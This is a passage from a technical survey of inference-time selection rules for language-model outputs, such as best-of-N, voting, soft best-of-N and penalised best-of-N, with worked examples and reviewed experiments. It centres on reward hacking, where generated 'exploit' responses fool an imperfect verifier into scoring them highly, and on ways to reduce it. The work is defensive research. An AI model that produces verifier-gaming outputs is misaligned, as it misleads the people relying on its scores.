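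On the shared question, five voters give 92% accuracy at N = 100, because the correct answer wins unless the samples include three or more exploits. At N = 256, accuracy falls to 53% with five voters but is 98% with 13, which keeps the share of samples that vote at about 5%. For large N, the correct answer wins if between 2% and 61% of samples vote. Below 2%, exploits make up at least half of the voters, and above 61%, the common wrong answer gets more votes than the correct one. On the harder question, the range is 2% to 21%.

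A vote among only the top 30 of 3,200 samples, or about 1%, would include too few samples here, because almost all of them would come from the roughly 32 exploits. This share worked for Cobbe and colleagues, which suggests that exploits were rarer in their samples.

*Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) took a weighted vote among all samples instead of only the top-ranked ones. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) kept only the samples with the highest generator confidence, then took a confidence-weighted vote among them. Its strictest setting keeps 10% of samples, which suits questions where few are reliable.

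A cut that strict needs a large pool of samples. The original results used 512 samples per question, so keeping 10% left about 51 voters. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applied similar filters to 128 samples, and the results differed only marginally from plain voting, except at the 10% setting, which left about 13 voters.

*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) varied how many of 32 samples could vote. It kept the samples in which the generator was most certain near the end of its response, then weighted their votes by verifier score. On the 2026 AIME problems, accuracy was 59.2% with 4 voters, 67.5% with 8, and 68.3% with either 16 or all 32. Best-of-N also reached 59.2%. On the 2025 problems, 16 voters beat all 32 by less than a point. With so few samples,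 most of the gain came from having enough voters.

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, replaced the sharp cut with a gradual one:

1. From the N scored samples, draw a subset of m with replacement.
2. Record the final answer of its highest-scoring sample.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, which needs no new samples or scores.
4. Return the most frequently recorded answer.

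The sample with the j-th highest score wins a round with probability (1 − (j − 1)/N)^m − (1 − j/N)^m. With N = 128 and m = 11, that is 8.3% for the top sample and 4.0% for the tenth. The rule is therefore a vote weighted by rank, so the scale of the scores does not matter. On the shared question, best-of-10 is right 88% of the time, so the correct answer is by far its most common result. Choosing the most common result instead of a single draw raises accuracy to over 99.9% at N = 100.

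With 128 samples, the rule from Rakhsha and colleagues beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, generator and verifier. With Qwen2.5-3B as the generator and a reward model called GRM, accuracy on MATH-500 was 64.0% for best-of-N, 66.4% for a plain vote, 67.5% for a weighted vote and 70.0% for their rule. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, their rule and best-of-N both scored about 77%, while the weighted vote scored 54.9%. Negative scores could explain the weighted vote's low accuracy, though Rakhsha and colleagues did not test this.

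Their rule needs no labelled questions, because they set m either to √N or to the value at which the results change least when m shrinks by a quarter. But m = √N grows with N, so accuracy eventually falls again. On the shared question, best-of-m returns the exploit more than half the time once m reaches 69, so the rule with m = √N usually returns it from N = 4,761 onward.

### Setting the threshold

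The recommended threshold, 3/(4C*), requires knowing how often the generator is right, which is usually unknown and differs between questions. But for any C at least as large as C*, a threshold of 3/(4C) gives the same bound with C in place of C*. One can therefore assume a minimum probability for the correct answer, such as 5%, and set the threshold at three quarters of that. Setting this minimum four times too low doubles the error term, while setting it too high can discard the correct answer.

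The number of samples limits how low the guess can be. For the third term of the bound to stay below 5% at N = 2,000, the correct answer needs a probability of at least 11%, which means a threshold of about 8%. The bound is very conservative, and the experiments used much lower thresholds, from 0.3% to 1.5%. But thresholds that low mostly remove answers that appear only a few times. On the shared question, a threshold of 0.5% would not remove the exploit at large N.

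One can measure the trade-off on a calibration set by recording, for each question, the frequency of the correct answer and the frequency of the most common wrong answer that scores above it. At large N, the filter gets the question right if the threshold is below the first frequency and above the second. If no wrong answer scores higher, any threshold below the correct answer's frequency works, and if the wrong answer is more common than the correct one, no threshold works. The best threshold is the one that gets the most calibration questions right, and finding it takes no new samples.

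The exact frequency threshold may not matter much near the peak. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (2026) drew 180 samples per input and used a frequency threshold, without a verifier, to decide which facts to extract from text. The score rose as the threshold removed rare predictions, peaked at 0.529 when a prediction needed 100 of the 180 votes, and fell at stricter thresholds. A simple majority of 91 votes scored 0.521.

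## Choosing at random among high-scoring samples

Votes and agreement filters need answers that a program can compare. Soft best-of-N needs only the verifier's scores, so it also works for summaries, essays and other text without a final answer.

### The procedure

1. Draw N responses and score each one with the verifier.
2. Give response i, which has score sᵢ, the weight exp(λsᵢ), where λ is a setting of zero or more.
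3. Divide each weight by the sum of all N weights.
4. Return one response, drawn with the resulting probabilities.

When λ = 0, every weight is 1, so the rule ignores the verifier and picks a sample uniformly at random. As λ grows, the probability of picking the highest-scoring sample approaches 1, so the rule approaches best-of-N. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much to trust differences in score.

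A response that scores 0.15 higher than another is e^(0.15λ) times as likely to be returned. On the shared question, an exploit scores 0.95 and a correct response scores 0.80, so the exploit is 3.9 times as likely as any single correct response with λ = 9 and 20 times as likely with λ = 20. With λ = 9, the rule returns the exploit 55% of the time from a batch of ten with one exploit and three correct responses, and 11% of the time from a batch of 100 with one exploit and 30 correct responses. Best-of-N would return the exploit in both cases.

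Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because the constant cancels in step 3. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so a λ tuned for one verifier may be far too large for another. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* avoids this by replacing scores with percentiles before applying the weights.

### A plateau below the best cap

As N grows, the probability of returning each kind of response tends to its share of the samples multiplied by its weight, divided by the total. On the shared question, accuracy therefore tends to

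0.30e^(0.80λ) / (0.30e^(0.80λ) + 0.40e^(0.40λ) + 0.29e^(0.20λ) + 0.01e^(0.95λ)).

| Accuracy on the shared question | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 32 | N = 100 | N = 256 | Unlimited N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| λ = 9 | 30% | 72% | 87% | 87% | 86% | 86% | 85.5% |
| λ = 20 | 30% | 74% | 89% | 81% | 69% | 64% | 60% |
| Best-of-N | 30% | 73% | 88% | 72% | 37% | 8% | 0% |

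With λ = 9, accuracy peaks at about 88% near N = 20, then slowly falls by two or three points. With λ = 20, it falls much further before leveling off at 60%. This final level approaches zero as λ goes to infinity.

No λ gives a plateau above 85.5%, while best-of-N reaches 88% at N = 10. Soft selection removes most of the decline on this question, but someone who can tune a cap on N would get higher accuracy that way with far fewer samples. Soft selection is more useful to someone who can't control N well, because drawing 256 samples instead of 10 lowers its accuracy by about one point, compared with 80 points for best-of-N.

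Tuning N and λ together does slightly better than tuning either alone. With N near 12 and λ near 14, accuracy is about 90%, because a batch with one exploit and several correct responses now has some chance of giving a correct one. But this approach needs a cap on N, and tuning two parameters takes more calibration data than tuning one.

The height of the plateau depends on how much the verifier overrates exploits. If exploits on the shared question scored 0.81 instead of 0.95, best-of-N would be no more accurate, but soft best-of-N would reach a plateau of 96% near λ = 18, well above the best cap. At that λ, soft best-of-N is over 1,000 times as likely to pick a given correct response as a given common wrong one, and only 1.2 times as likely to pick a given exploit as a given correct response. Soft selection therefore works well when the verifier slightly overrates many bad responses, but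 poorly when it greatly overrates a few.

### Choosing λ

When λ rises slightly, responses whose percentile is above the batch's weighted average become more likely to be chosen, and those below it become less likely. Average true reward therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true reward and percentile among the responses that the rule might return. If the covariance is positive, higher-ranked responses are still better on average and λ should rise, but if it is negative, they tend to be worse and λ should fall. The covariance is zero at the best λ for a fixed N, and HedgeTune searches for this point numerically.

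The covariance must be computed within each batch and then averaged over batches. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* writes it as a single covariance over all returned responses in the main text, but the derivation in its appendix gives the within-batch version. The two differ when N is small because some batches happen to contain more good responses, and those batches tend to have both higher scores and higher true reward. This variation between batches adds to the overall covariance, although λ does not affect which batch the generator produces.

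For answers that are right or wrong, the covariance is zero when the correct and wrong responses that the rule returns have the same average score. Correct responses to the shared question always score 0.80. With λ = 0 and many samples, the returned wrong responses average 0.33, so λ should rise. With λ = 20, nearly all of them are exploits, which score 0.95, so λ should fall. With λ = 8.8, about 74% of them are exploits and 23% are the common mistake, and their average is 0.80, so this is the best λ for unlimited N. The same calculation on percentiles, with ties broken at random, gives a best λ of 11.4 and a plateau of 86.3%, still below the best cap.

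One advantage over a cap is that the best λ does not depend on how often the generator is right, provided that N is large and all correct responses score the same. The odds of a wrong answer are the total weight of the wrong responses divided by the total weight of the correct ones. If the generator became twice as likely to be right, with the same mix of mistakes, these odds would fall by the same factor at every λ, so the same λ would still minimize them. On the harder question, where only one response in ten is correct, the mix of mistakes also changes, but the best λ rises only from 8.8 to 9.4, while the best cap rises from 10 to 23. The plateau there is 64%, compared with 73% for best-of-N at its best cap.

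Accuracy has a single peak in λ on both questions, because each kind of wrong response adds an exponential to the odds of a wrong choice, and a sum of exponentials has only one lowest point. There may be several peaks when correct responses differ in score. According to the paper, its guarantee of one turning point does not cover soft best-of-N, and standard estimates became numerically unstable. Its synthetic test used 150 values of λ from 0 to 20. Sweeping λ this way needs no new samples, so it is the safer choice here too.

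### What soft best-of-N approximates

Verdun and colleagues proposed soft best-of-N in 2025 as a way to sample from what theorists call a tilted distribution. This distribution multiplies the generator's probability for each response by exp(λ × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. It is the ideal distribution that Best-of-Poisson also approximates, and it maximises

average score − (1/λ) × KL divergence from the generator.

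The rescaling requires a sum over every text that the generator could write, which soft best-of-N replaces with a sum over N samples. Verdun and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and the one that soft best-of-N produces shrinks in proportion to 1/N. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) builds on this theorem. It also lists *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian and colleagues, 2025) among the theoretical work on reward hacking that offers remedies.

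The theorem explains why accuracy levels off. For a fixed λ, more samples only bring the rule closer to one fixed distribution, which has a fixed accuracy. On the shared question with λ = 20, accuracy is 9 points above its limit at N = 100 and under 4 points above it at N = 256, so the gap shrinks roughly as 1/N. The theorem does not guarantee that the limit is high, because the tilted distribution is optimal for the verifier's score and its accuracy can be anything from excellent to zero.

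### Does limiting KL divergence help?

Soft selection limits how much the returned responses differ from the generator's usual ones. Yu and colleagues argue that this adds little, because best-of-N is already effectively KL-regularised unless N grows exponentially. They suggest this is probably why the methods in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* improve only slightly on best-of-N.

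The argument rests on a known bound. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, credits it to Beirami and colleagues: the KL divergence between best-of-N and the generator is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

When no two responses have the same score, best-of-N reaches this value exactly. It is 1.4 at N = 10, 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. Reaching a divergence of K takes roughly e^(K+1) samples.

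On the shared question, the two ways of limiting divergence perform almost equally well. Best-of-10 is right 88% of the time with a divergence of 1.09 from the generator, while soft best-of-N with λ = 9 and unlimited samples is right 85.5% of the time with a divergence of 1.06. So Yu and colleagues are right that a penalty on KL divergence adds little once N is well chosen.

The slow growth of its divergence does not make best-of-N safe. A rule that always returned the exploit would have a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, and best-of-N gets close to this with a few hundred samples.

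KL divergence is also a poor guide to which rule is better. A rule that always returned a correct response to the shared question would have a divergence of ln(1/0.30), or about 1.2, which is higher than best-of-10's. A limit of 1.1 would rule it out. Wahi argues more generally that a method that goes far from the generator may move towards responses that the verifier scores accurately, while a small move may put a lot of probability on an exploit that the generator already writes fairly often. His paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments with language models.

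### Tests on language models

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tested soft best-of-N on an artificial verifier and a set of trained ones. For the artificial one, a model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and another model's scores served as the true rewards. The verifier's scores matched the true rewards except among the top 5% to 20% of summaries, where a higher true reward meant a lower score. The test measured how often the selected summary's true reward beat a random summary's by at least 10%.

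Best-of-N improved and then got worse as N grew. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-N with the best λ did 10% better than best-of-N once N reached about 50. This figure compares the two rules at the same N, and the paper doesn't compare soft best-of-N with best-of-N at its tuned cap. On the shared question, comparing the rules at N = 100 would favour soft selection by 49 points, although soft selection plateaus at a lower accuracy than best-of-N reaches at the cap.

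The published description also makes the size of the gain hard to explain. If the ranking is reversed only within the top 5%, the highest score goes to a summary at the bottom of that 5%, which is still better than about 95% of all summaries. Best-of-N could then lose only a little quality, however large N is. The code may have differed from the description.

The second test is more realistic. AlpacaRM, a model trained on human preferences, supplied the true reward. The verifiers were much smaller models, with 44 million parameters, trained on pairs of responses that AlpacaRM had ranked. Each was trained on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, and for half of the verifiers, 25% of the labels were random noise. With four random seeds per setting, there were 32 verifiers, and each scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 requests.

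Samples here are not simply right or wrong, so the paper plots average true reward against N. Under best-of-N, true reward fell after reaching a peak. The decline was larger with noisy labels and with less training data, but it also appeared with clean labels. Where it appeared, soft best-of-N with a selected λ reached about the same peak and then stayed almost flat instead of declining. The paper does not report an average gain across the 32 verifiers.

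For some verifiers, true reward fell from the first extra sample. The best λ was then zero, equivalent to N = 1 in best-of-N, which means ignoring the verifier. A calibration set can reveal that a verifier makes selection worse, a problem that softening cannot fix. In a few other runs, true reward fell or stayed level at small N and then rose at large N. The paper calls this "reward grokking" and does not explain it. A cap chosen at small N would miss the later rise.

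According to the conference slides for *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tuning also reduces the decline on MMLU Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult exam questions, even with 8-billion-parameter verifiers.

### Tests on a simulated robot

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied best-of-N to robot movements in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence, and the verifier scored the prediction, weighting safety and task progress equally. The robot carried out the first five control steps of the chosen sequence and then chose again.

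The evaluation consisted of ten attempts at each of 60 task cases from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark. The cases covered grasping, handing objects to people and avoiding obstacles or hands. Results for all 60 cases are therefore based on 600 attempts, and results for smaller groups of tasks are based on fewer. An attempt counted as a safe completion if the robot reached the goal without breaking a safety constraint.

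The study's strength is its control over the verifier's errors. The robot always acted in an accurate simulation, and only the verifier's copy was wrong. In one version, random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm shifted the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

With an accurate verifier, raising N from 1 to 75 lifted safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share of attempts with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty verifiers, pooled over the three errors, safe completion rose only to 47.0% and violations fell only to 9.1%. Performance did not decline overall between N = 1 and N = 75, but some groups of tasks got worse. On the hardest tasks involving people, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues picked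 these groups after seeing the results. With 18 repetitions instead of ten, safe completion on those hardest tasks fell from 77% to 64%.

The extra samples included more unsafe movements that the verifier predicted to be safe. For part of the analysis, the team considered a stricter rule that discards every movement with a predicted violation and then picks the remaining one with the most progress. Under position noise, the number of decisions at which this rule chose an unsafe movement rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. The rule cannot filter out these movements because the verifier predicts no violation for them.

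They then fixed N at 75 and replaced best-of-N with soft selection. They divided the scores by their typical spread within a batch and multiplied them by β, which has the same role as λ. They tried β = 0.5, 2, 8 and 16.

| Verifier error | β | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
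| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 2 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Soft selection produced 26 more safe completions out of 600 with each faulty arm, but only 8 more under position noise. The noise made scores vary more than four times as much within a batch as the faulty arms did. Most of that variation was unrelated to which movement was better, so no β could preserve much useful information. With β = 0.5, selection was so close to random that the faulty arms lost most of the verifier's benefit. No single β was best for both safety and completion under every error.

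The gains with the faulty arms are promising but uncertain. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of a difference between two results would be about 2.9 points, so a gain of 4.3 points is about 1.5 standard errors. Each gain also comes from the best of four values of β tried on the same 60 cases. Comparing the results case by case would probably reduce the standard error, but the paper reports a separate interval for each result.

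Soft selection with a faulty arm reached 53.0% and 52.2%, more than the 49.8% of best-of-75 with an accurate verifier. Undoing the verifier's errors cannot explain that gain. Part of it may be chance, or randomness may help for some other reason. For example, even the accurate verifier evaluates only the next five control steps, so the movement it scores highest may not be the best one for the whole task.

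Khattar and colleagues also tested whether changing the balance between safety and progress would help. They fitted one pair of weights per type of error, following the paper on SLOP by Wang and colleagues, which fits weights for several scorers on calibration data. They compared soft selection with the fitted weights to soft selection with equal weights, both at β = 16.

| Verifier error | Attempts | Safe completion, equal → fitted weights | Violations, equal → fitted weights |
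|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 570 | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 570 | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |
| Noise in object positions | 600 | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |

For the faulty arms, the weights were fitted on three cases and tested on the other 57. On the tasks involving people where best-of-N had declined, fitted weights gave 43 safe completions out of 50 at N = 75, compared with 34 for equal weights. Over all cases with the same error, the gain was under two points. With the weak arm, both measures got worse. Under position noise, the fitted weight on safety was zero, which is consistent with the rise in violations. These figures come from the same 60 cases that supplied the fitting data.

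Fitting the weights also changed how sharp the selection was. With the arm that responded too strongly, equal weights multiplied each score by about 350 before the exponential. The fitted weights multiplied safety by 93 and progress by 193, so the selection became softer and gave progress more weight than safety. Any improvement could come from either change.

### When randomness is a cost

Random selection lowers accuracy on questions where the verifier's top choice is right. If the shared question had no exploits, best-of-256 would be almost always correct, while soft best-of-N with λ = 9 would be right 96% of the time. On a mix of questions with and without exploits, soft best-of-256 becomes more accurate than ordinary best-of-256 once about one question in 20 has exploits. Best-of-10 would do slightly better than both on such a mix.

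The loss from choosing at random is larger when answers can be compared. Soft best-of-N returns each final answer with probability equal to its share of the total weight. The exponential vote of Taubenfeld and colleagues adds up the same weights but returns the answer with the largest total. On the shared question with λ = 9 and many samples, the correct answer has 85.5% of the weight, so soft best-of-N returns it 85.5% of the time and the vote returns it almost always. There is no good reason to choose at random when a question has a checkable final answer and a vote could use the same weights. Soft selection makes more sense for free text, which has no matching final answers whose weights can be added.

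The SLOP paper by Wang and colleagues contains a similar case with two possible answers. Suppose that a model's log-odds for the correct answer are normally distributed across questions, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Choosing the more probable answer is right 84% of the time, while sampling an answer in proportion to its probability is right about 70% of the time. Sampling approaches 84% only as the weights grow without bound, and in that limit it is no longer random.

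Randomness also makes a result harder to reproduce, for instance when someone needs to check a calculation or investigate a complaint. On the shared question with λ = 9 and a large stored pool, two runs of soft best-of-N on the same pool return different answers about one time in four. Best-of-N always returns the same response unless scores tie. Storing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but a different seed might have given a different answer.

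## Penalising unusual or uncertain samples

Soft selection makes an exploit less likely to win by following the verifier's ranking less strictly, but this also loses some of the ranking's useful information. A penalty instead lowers the scores of suspicious responses before the highest-scoring one is chosen, using extra information such as how far a response differs from what the generator usually writes. Regularized best-of-N and *caution* both work this way. InferenceTimePessimism, by Huang and colleagues, stays close to the generator's usual responses by limiting how much selection can raise the probability of any response.

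### How large a penalty has to be

On the shared question, a penalty of 0.2 lowers the exploit's score from 0.95 to 0.75, below the 0.80 of a correct response. A correct response therefore wins whenever the samples include one, so accuracy equals coverage.

| Penalty on exploits | Penalty on correct responses | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 32 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73% | 88% | 72% | 37% |
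| 0.1 | 0 | 73% | 88% | 72% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 76% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 73% | 88% | 72% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 11% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.1, the exploit still ranks first. Its penalty has to exceed the correct solution's by more than 0.15. If the correct solution is as unusual as the exploit, both lose 0.2 and accuracy falls as before.

In the last row, the penalty lowers the correct solution's score to 0.35 because the solution is so unusual. The common wrong answer scores 0.40, so the penalty reverses the verifier's correct ranking. This is most likely on hard questions, where the generator's typical answer is wrong and a correct one is unusual.

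Real penalties also vary between exploits. If one exploit in a hundred escapes the penalty, the rule only delays the decline in accuracy, like the rule in the earlier example that removed 99 of every 100 exploits.

### Distance from the other samples

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, measure how unusual a response is by comparing it with the other samples. Their rule works as follows:

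1. Draw N responses and score each one with the verifier.
2. Turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a separate small model.
3. For each response, average the cosine similarity between its embedding and those of all N responses.
4. Multiply the average by a setting γ, add it to the verifier's score, and return the response with the highest total.

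The rule therefore maximises

score(y) + γ × (1/N) Σ similarity(y, y′),

where the sum runs over all N responses y′. Adding the similarity has the same effect as subtracting a distance equal to 1 minus the similarity. With γ = 0, the rule is best-of-N. With a very large γ, it ignores the verifier and returns the most central response, a method known as minimum Bayes risk decoding.

Jinnai and colleagues checked that average similarity measures centrality. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 requests from AlpacaFarm and reduced the embeddings to their ten main dimensions. A response's average similarity had a correlation of −0.85 with its distance from the centre.

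Similarity measures agreement between responses, as matching answers do in a vote, but it also works for free text. If two responses to the same question have a similarity of 1 when they end in the same answer and 0 otherwise, then with many samples, a response's average similarity is the share of samples that give its answer.

| Kind of sample | Verifier score | Average similarity | Total with γ = 1 |
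|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.30 | **1.10** |
| Common wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Scattered wrong answers | 0.20 | close to 0 | 0.20 |
| Exploit | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

For large N, the rule selects the correct answer when γ is between 0.52 and 4, the exploit when γ is lower, and the common wrong answer when γ is higher.

No γ works on the harder question, where the correct answer has 10% of the samples and the common wrong answer has 60%. The correct answer beats the exploit only when γ is above 1.67, but the common wrong answer overtakes the correct one at 0.8. A weighted vote with sharpened scores solves this question, and so does a 5% agreement filter. The similarity bonus fails because each additional sample that repeats the common mistake raises that mistake's score.

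Embedding similarities vary much less than this example assumes, because all responses to a question share a topic and much of their wording. If two responses had a similarity of 0.9 when their answers matched and 0.8 when they didn't, the useful range of γ on the shared question would be 5.2 to 40, ten times higher. A wrong calculation worded like a correct one would lose almost no similarity.

The penalty is also bounded. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the penalty can change the gap between two samples' total scores by at most 2γ. If the verifier's scores have no upper limit and larger batches keep turning up exploits with higher scores, one of them will eventually be selected despite the penalty.

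### Penalising improbable text

The same paper tests another penalty, the KL divergence between the selected response and the generator. For a single response, this divergence is the negative log of the probability the generator assigns to it, so subtracting γ times the divergence adds γ times the log-probability to the verifier's score.

On the shared question, penalising unusual answers looks like a good idea if the penalty uses each answer's probability. The rule picks the answer with the highest s + γ ln p, where s is the answer's score and p is its probability. The correct answer wins for γ between 0.044 and 1.39 on the shared question, and between 0.065 and 0.22 on the harder one. The range for the shared question is the same as that of the temperature in the exponential vote of Taubenfeld and colleagues, because the answer with the highest s + γ ln p is also the one with the highest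 p × exp(s/γ).

A language model, however, assigns probabilities to exact texts, not answers. "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." therefore count as different texts when the divergence is computed, though their embeddings are close together. For 128 responses to a question about Broadway actors, Jinnai and colleagues found divergences from 627 to 5,870, with a mean of 1,854. Multiplying these by a γ of only 0.0001 would still spread the totals by about 0.5, which could outweigh the verifier's scores.

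The penalty also favours short responses, whether or not they are good, because each additional word lowers the probability of the whole text.

### How regularized best-of-N performed

Jinnai and colleagues tested their rule on AlpacaFarm and on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. Two generators, Mistral 7B SFT and Dolly 3B, wrote up to 128 responses per request. Three fairly weak reward models served as verifiers, and a stronger one, Eurus, supplied the true reward. On AlpacaFarm, the verifiers' rank correlations with Eurus were only 0.32 to 0.40.

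γ was chosen on 1,000 separate requests at N = 128 and used for every N. The rule's responses had higher Eurus scores than those of best-of-N in most settings, even though their verifier scores were lower. Ten requests were enough to find a γ close to the best. But the best γ varied from 0.05 to 20 across verifiers and datasets, and for one verifier it was always 20, the largest value tried.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues repeated the comparison with five verifiers and 128 responses from Mistral in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025). They measured how often Eurus scored the selected response higher than the one that best-of-128 selected, counting a tie as half a win, so a rule at 50% is as good as best-of-N. They also tried a much simpler penalty, γ divided by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response, which is larger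 for shorter responses.

The three figures in each cell are win rates in percent on AlpacaFarm, harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Verifier | Distance from other samples | Log-probability | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 50.6 / 52.1 / 52.5 | 47.7 / 48.2 / 44.9 | 52.0 / 52.2 / 52.7 |
| SHP-Large | 50.2 / 62.2 / 52.4 | 26.4 / 46.9 / 19.9 | 50.3 / 54.8 / 49.9 |
| SHP-XL | 49.0 / 57.1 / 50.1 | 26.2 / 40.4 / 13.9 | 50.2 / 54.2 / 50.8 |
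| PairRM | 50.7 / 50.0 / 50.1 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.1 / 50.0 / 50.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 49.9 / 49.9 / 49.9 | 48.6 / 47.4 / 50.0 | 50.8 / 51.6 / 50.2 |

The distance penalty beat best-of-N in 10 of 15 settings, but mostly by very little. With 805 to 1,000 requests per dataset, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is up to 1.8 points, so only the win rates of 62.2% and 57.1% clearly stand out. Both come from harmlessness, where the two verifiers had correlations with Eurus of only 0.09 and 0.14. The penalty thus helped most where using the verifier was worse than choosing at random. With SHP-Large on that dataset, a random response beat best-of-128 in 52.7% of comparisons, and the most central response did so in 57.4%.

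The distance penalty did not improve results with RM-Mistral-7B, the verifier that agreed best with Eurus. Ichihara and colleagues note that a conservative rule can lower performance when the verifier is already good.

The log-probability penalty never performed best. Tuning chose the smallest available γ, 0.0001, in all 15 settings, which suggests that turning the penalty off would have been best on the calibration data.

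The length penalty did about as well as the distance penalty and needs no embeddings. Ichihara and colleagues report that it never underperformed, although their table has one win rate of 49.9%. Eurus is also a learned model, and if it shares the common bias toward long responses, its scores would favour this penalty because of length rather than quality. Neither paper used human judges.

Ichihara and colleagues also explain why a penalty should help. For versions of these rules that return a random response from a chosen distribution, they show that subtracting the distance penalty is equivalent to planning for the worst verifier errors when the errors on two responses can differ by at most γ times the distance between them. The guarantee therefore suits a verifier that makes similar mistakes on similar texts, but not one that a few misplaced words can fool. The researchers did not measure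 whether real verifiers meet this condition, and the random versions did no better in their tests.

### Limiting how much selection can favour a response

InferenceTimePessimism needs no embeddings. It uses the verifier's scores to choose a distribution over responses that maximises

average score − β × χ² divergence from the generator.

The χ² divergence is half the average of (q/p − 1)² over the generator's responses, where p is the probability that the generator gives a response and q is the probability that the rule returns it. Squaring heavily penalises relying on rare responses. On the shared question, the χ² divergence is 1.2 for always returning a correct response and 49.5 for always returning the exploit. The KL divergences are much closer, at 1.2 and 4.6.

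The best distribution has a simple form. The rule multiplies the generator's probability for each response by max(s − τ, 0)/β, where s is the score and τ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below τ never come back, and above τ the weight rises in a straight line. Huang and colleagues sample from this distribution as follows:

1. Draw N responses and score each one.
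2. Find the cutoff τ at which the average of max(s − τ, 0) over these responses equals β.
3. Draw N more responses and go through them one at a time. Accept each with probability max(s − τ, 0)/(R − τ), where R is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, draw one more and return it.

In the experiments, they reused the first N responses in step 3 and returned the best-of-N response if the rule accepted none.

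Finding τ requires sorting the scores and going through them once. Suppose ten samples of the shared question include three correct responses, four with the common wrong answer, two scattered wrong ones and one exploit, and that β = 0.1. The average score is 0.535, so the initial guess for τ is 0.535 − 0.1 = 0.435. The lowest scores fall below this and should have no weight, so the algorithm drops them and recalculates. It stops at τ = 0.5875, with only the correct responses and the exploit above the cutoff.

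With R = 1, step 3 accepts a correct response with probability 0.52 and the exploit with probability 0.88. If the new samples have the same mix, the first accepted response is correct 64% of the time. Soft best-of-N with λ = 9 returns a correct response from this batch 43% of the time, and best-of-N never does.

The cutoff is the fair-cap value from the rule of Kalayci and colleagues, with β in place of the cost of a sample. The two rules use it very differently. Kalayci and colleagues keep sampling until a score exceeds it, whereas InferenceTimePessimism uses it to decide how likely it is to accept each score. Its accuracy also depends on β:

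| β | Shared question, unlimited N | Harder question, unlimited N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 77% |
| 0.045 | 94% | 88% |
| 0.125 | 96% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 18% |
| Best-of-N at its best cap | 88% | 73% |

With β = 0.125, the cutoff on the shared question is just above 0.40, which excludes the common wrong answer while keeping the exploit's advantage as small as possible. On the harder question, the same β puts the cutoff at 0.29, which doesn't exclude the common wrong answer. A β of 0.045 works well on both questions and beats the best cap on each. With β at or below 0.0015, only exploits score above the cutoff, and the plateau is at zero.

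### What the theorems guarantee

Huang and colleagues assume that the verifier error ε is small, but as with the agreement filter, the verifier can still make large errors on rare responses. They use a coefficient C to measure how well the generator covers good responses. On questions with right or wrong answers, C equals the coverage coefficient of Di and colleagues, which is 3.3 on the shared question. The bounds below apply to scores between 0 and 1 and hold up to constant factors that the theorems do not specify.

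For every selection rule, some combination of generator, verifier and true quality leads to a regret of at least ε√C/4.

For best-of-N, when C also limits how much more probable any single good response must become, regret is at most about

exp(−N/C) + ε√N.

As N grows, the chance of having drawn no good response shrinks, but the loss from the verifier's errors grows. With ε = 0.05 and C = 3.3, the bound is smallest near N = 10, at about 0.05 + 0.16. By N = 400 the second term has reached 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

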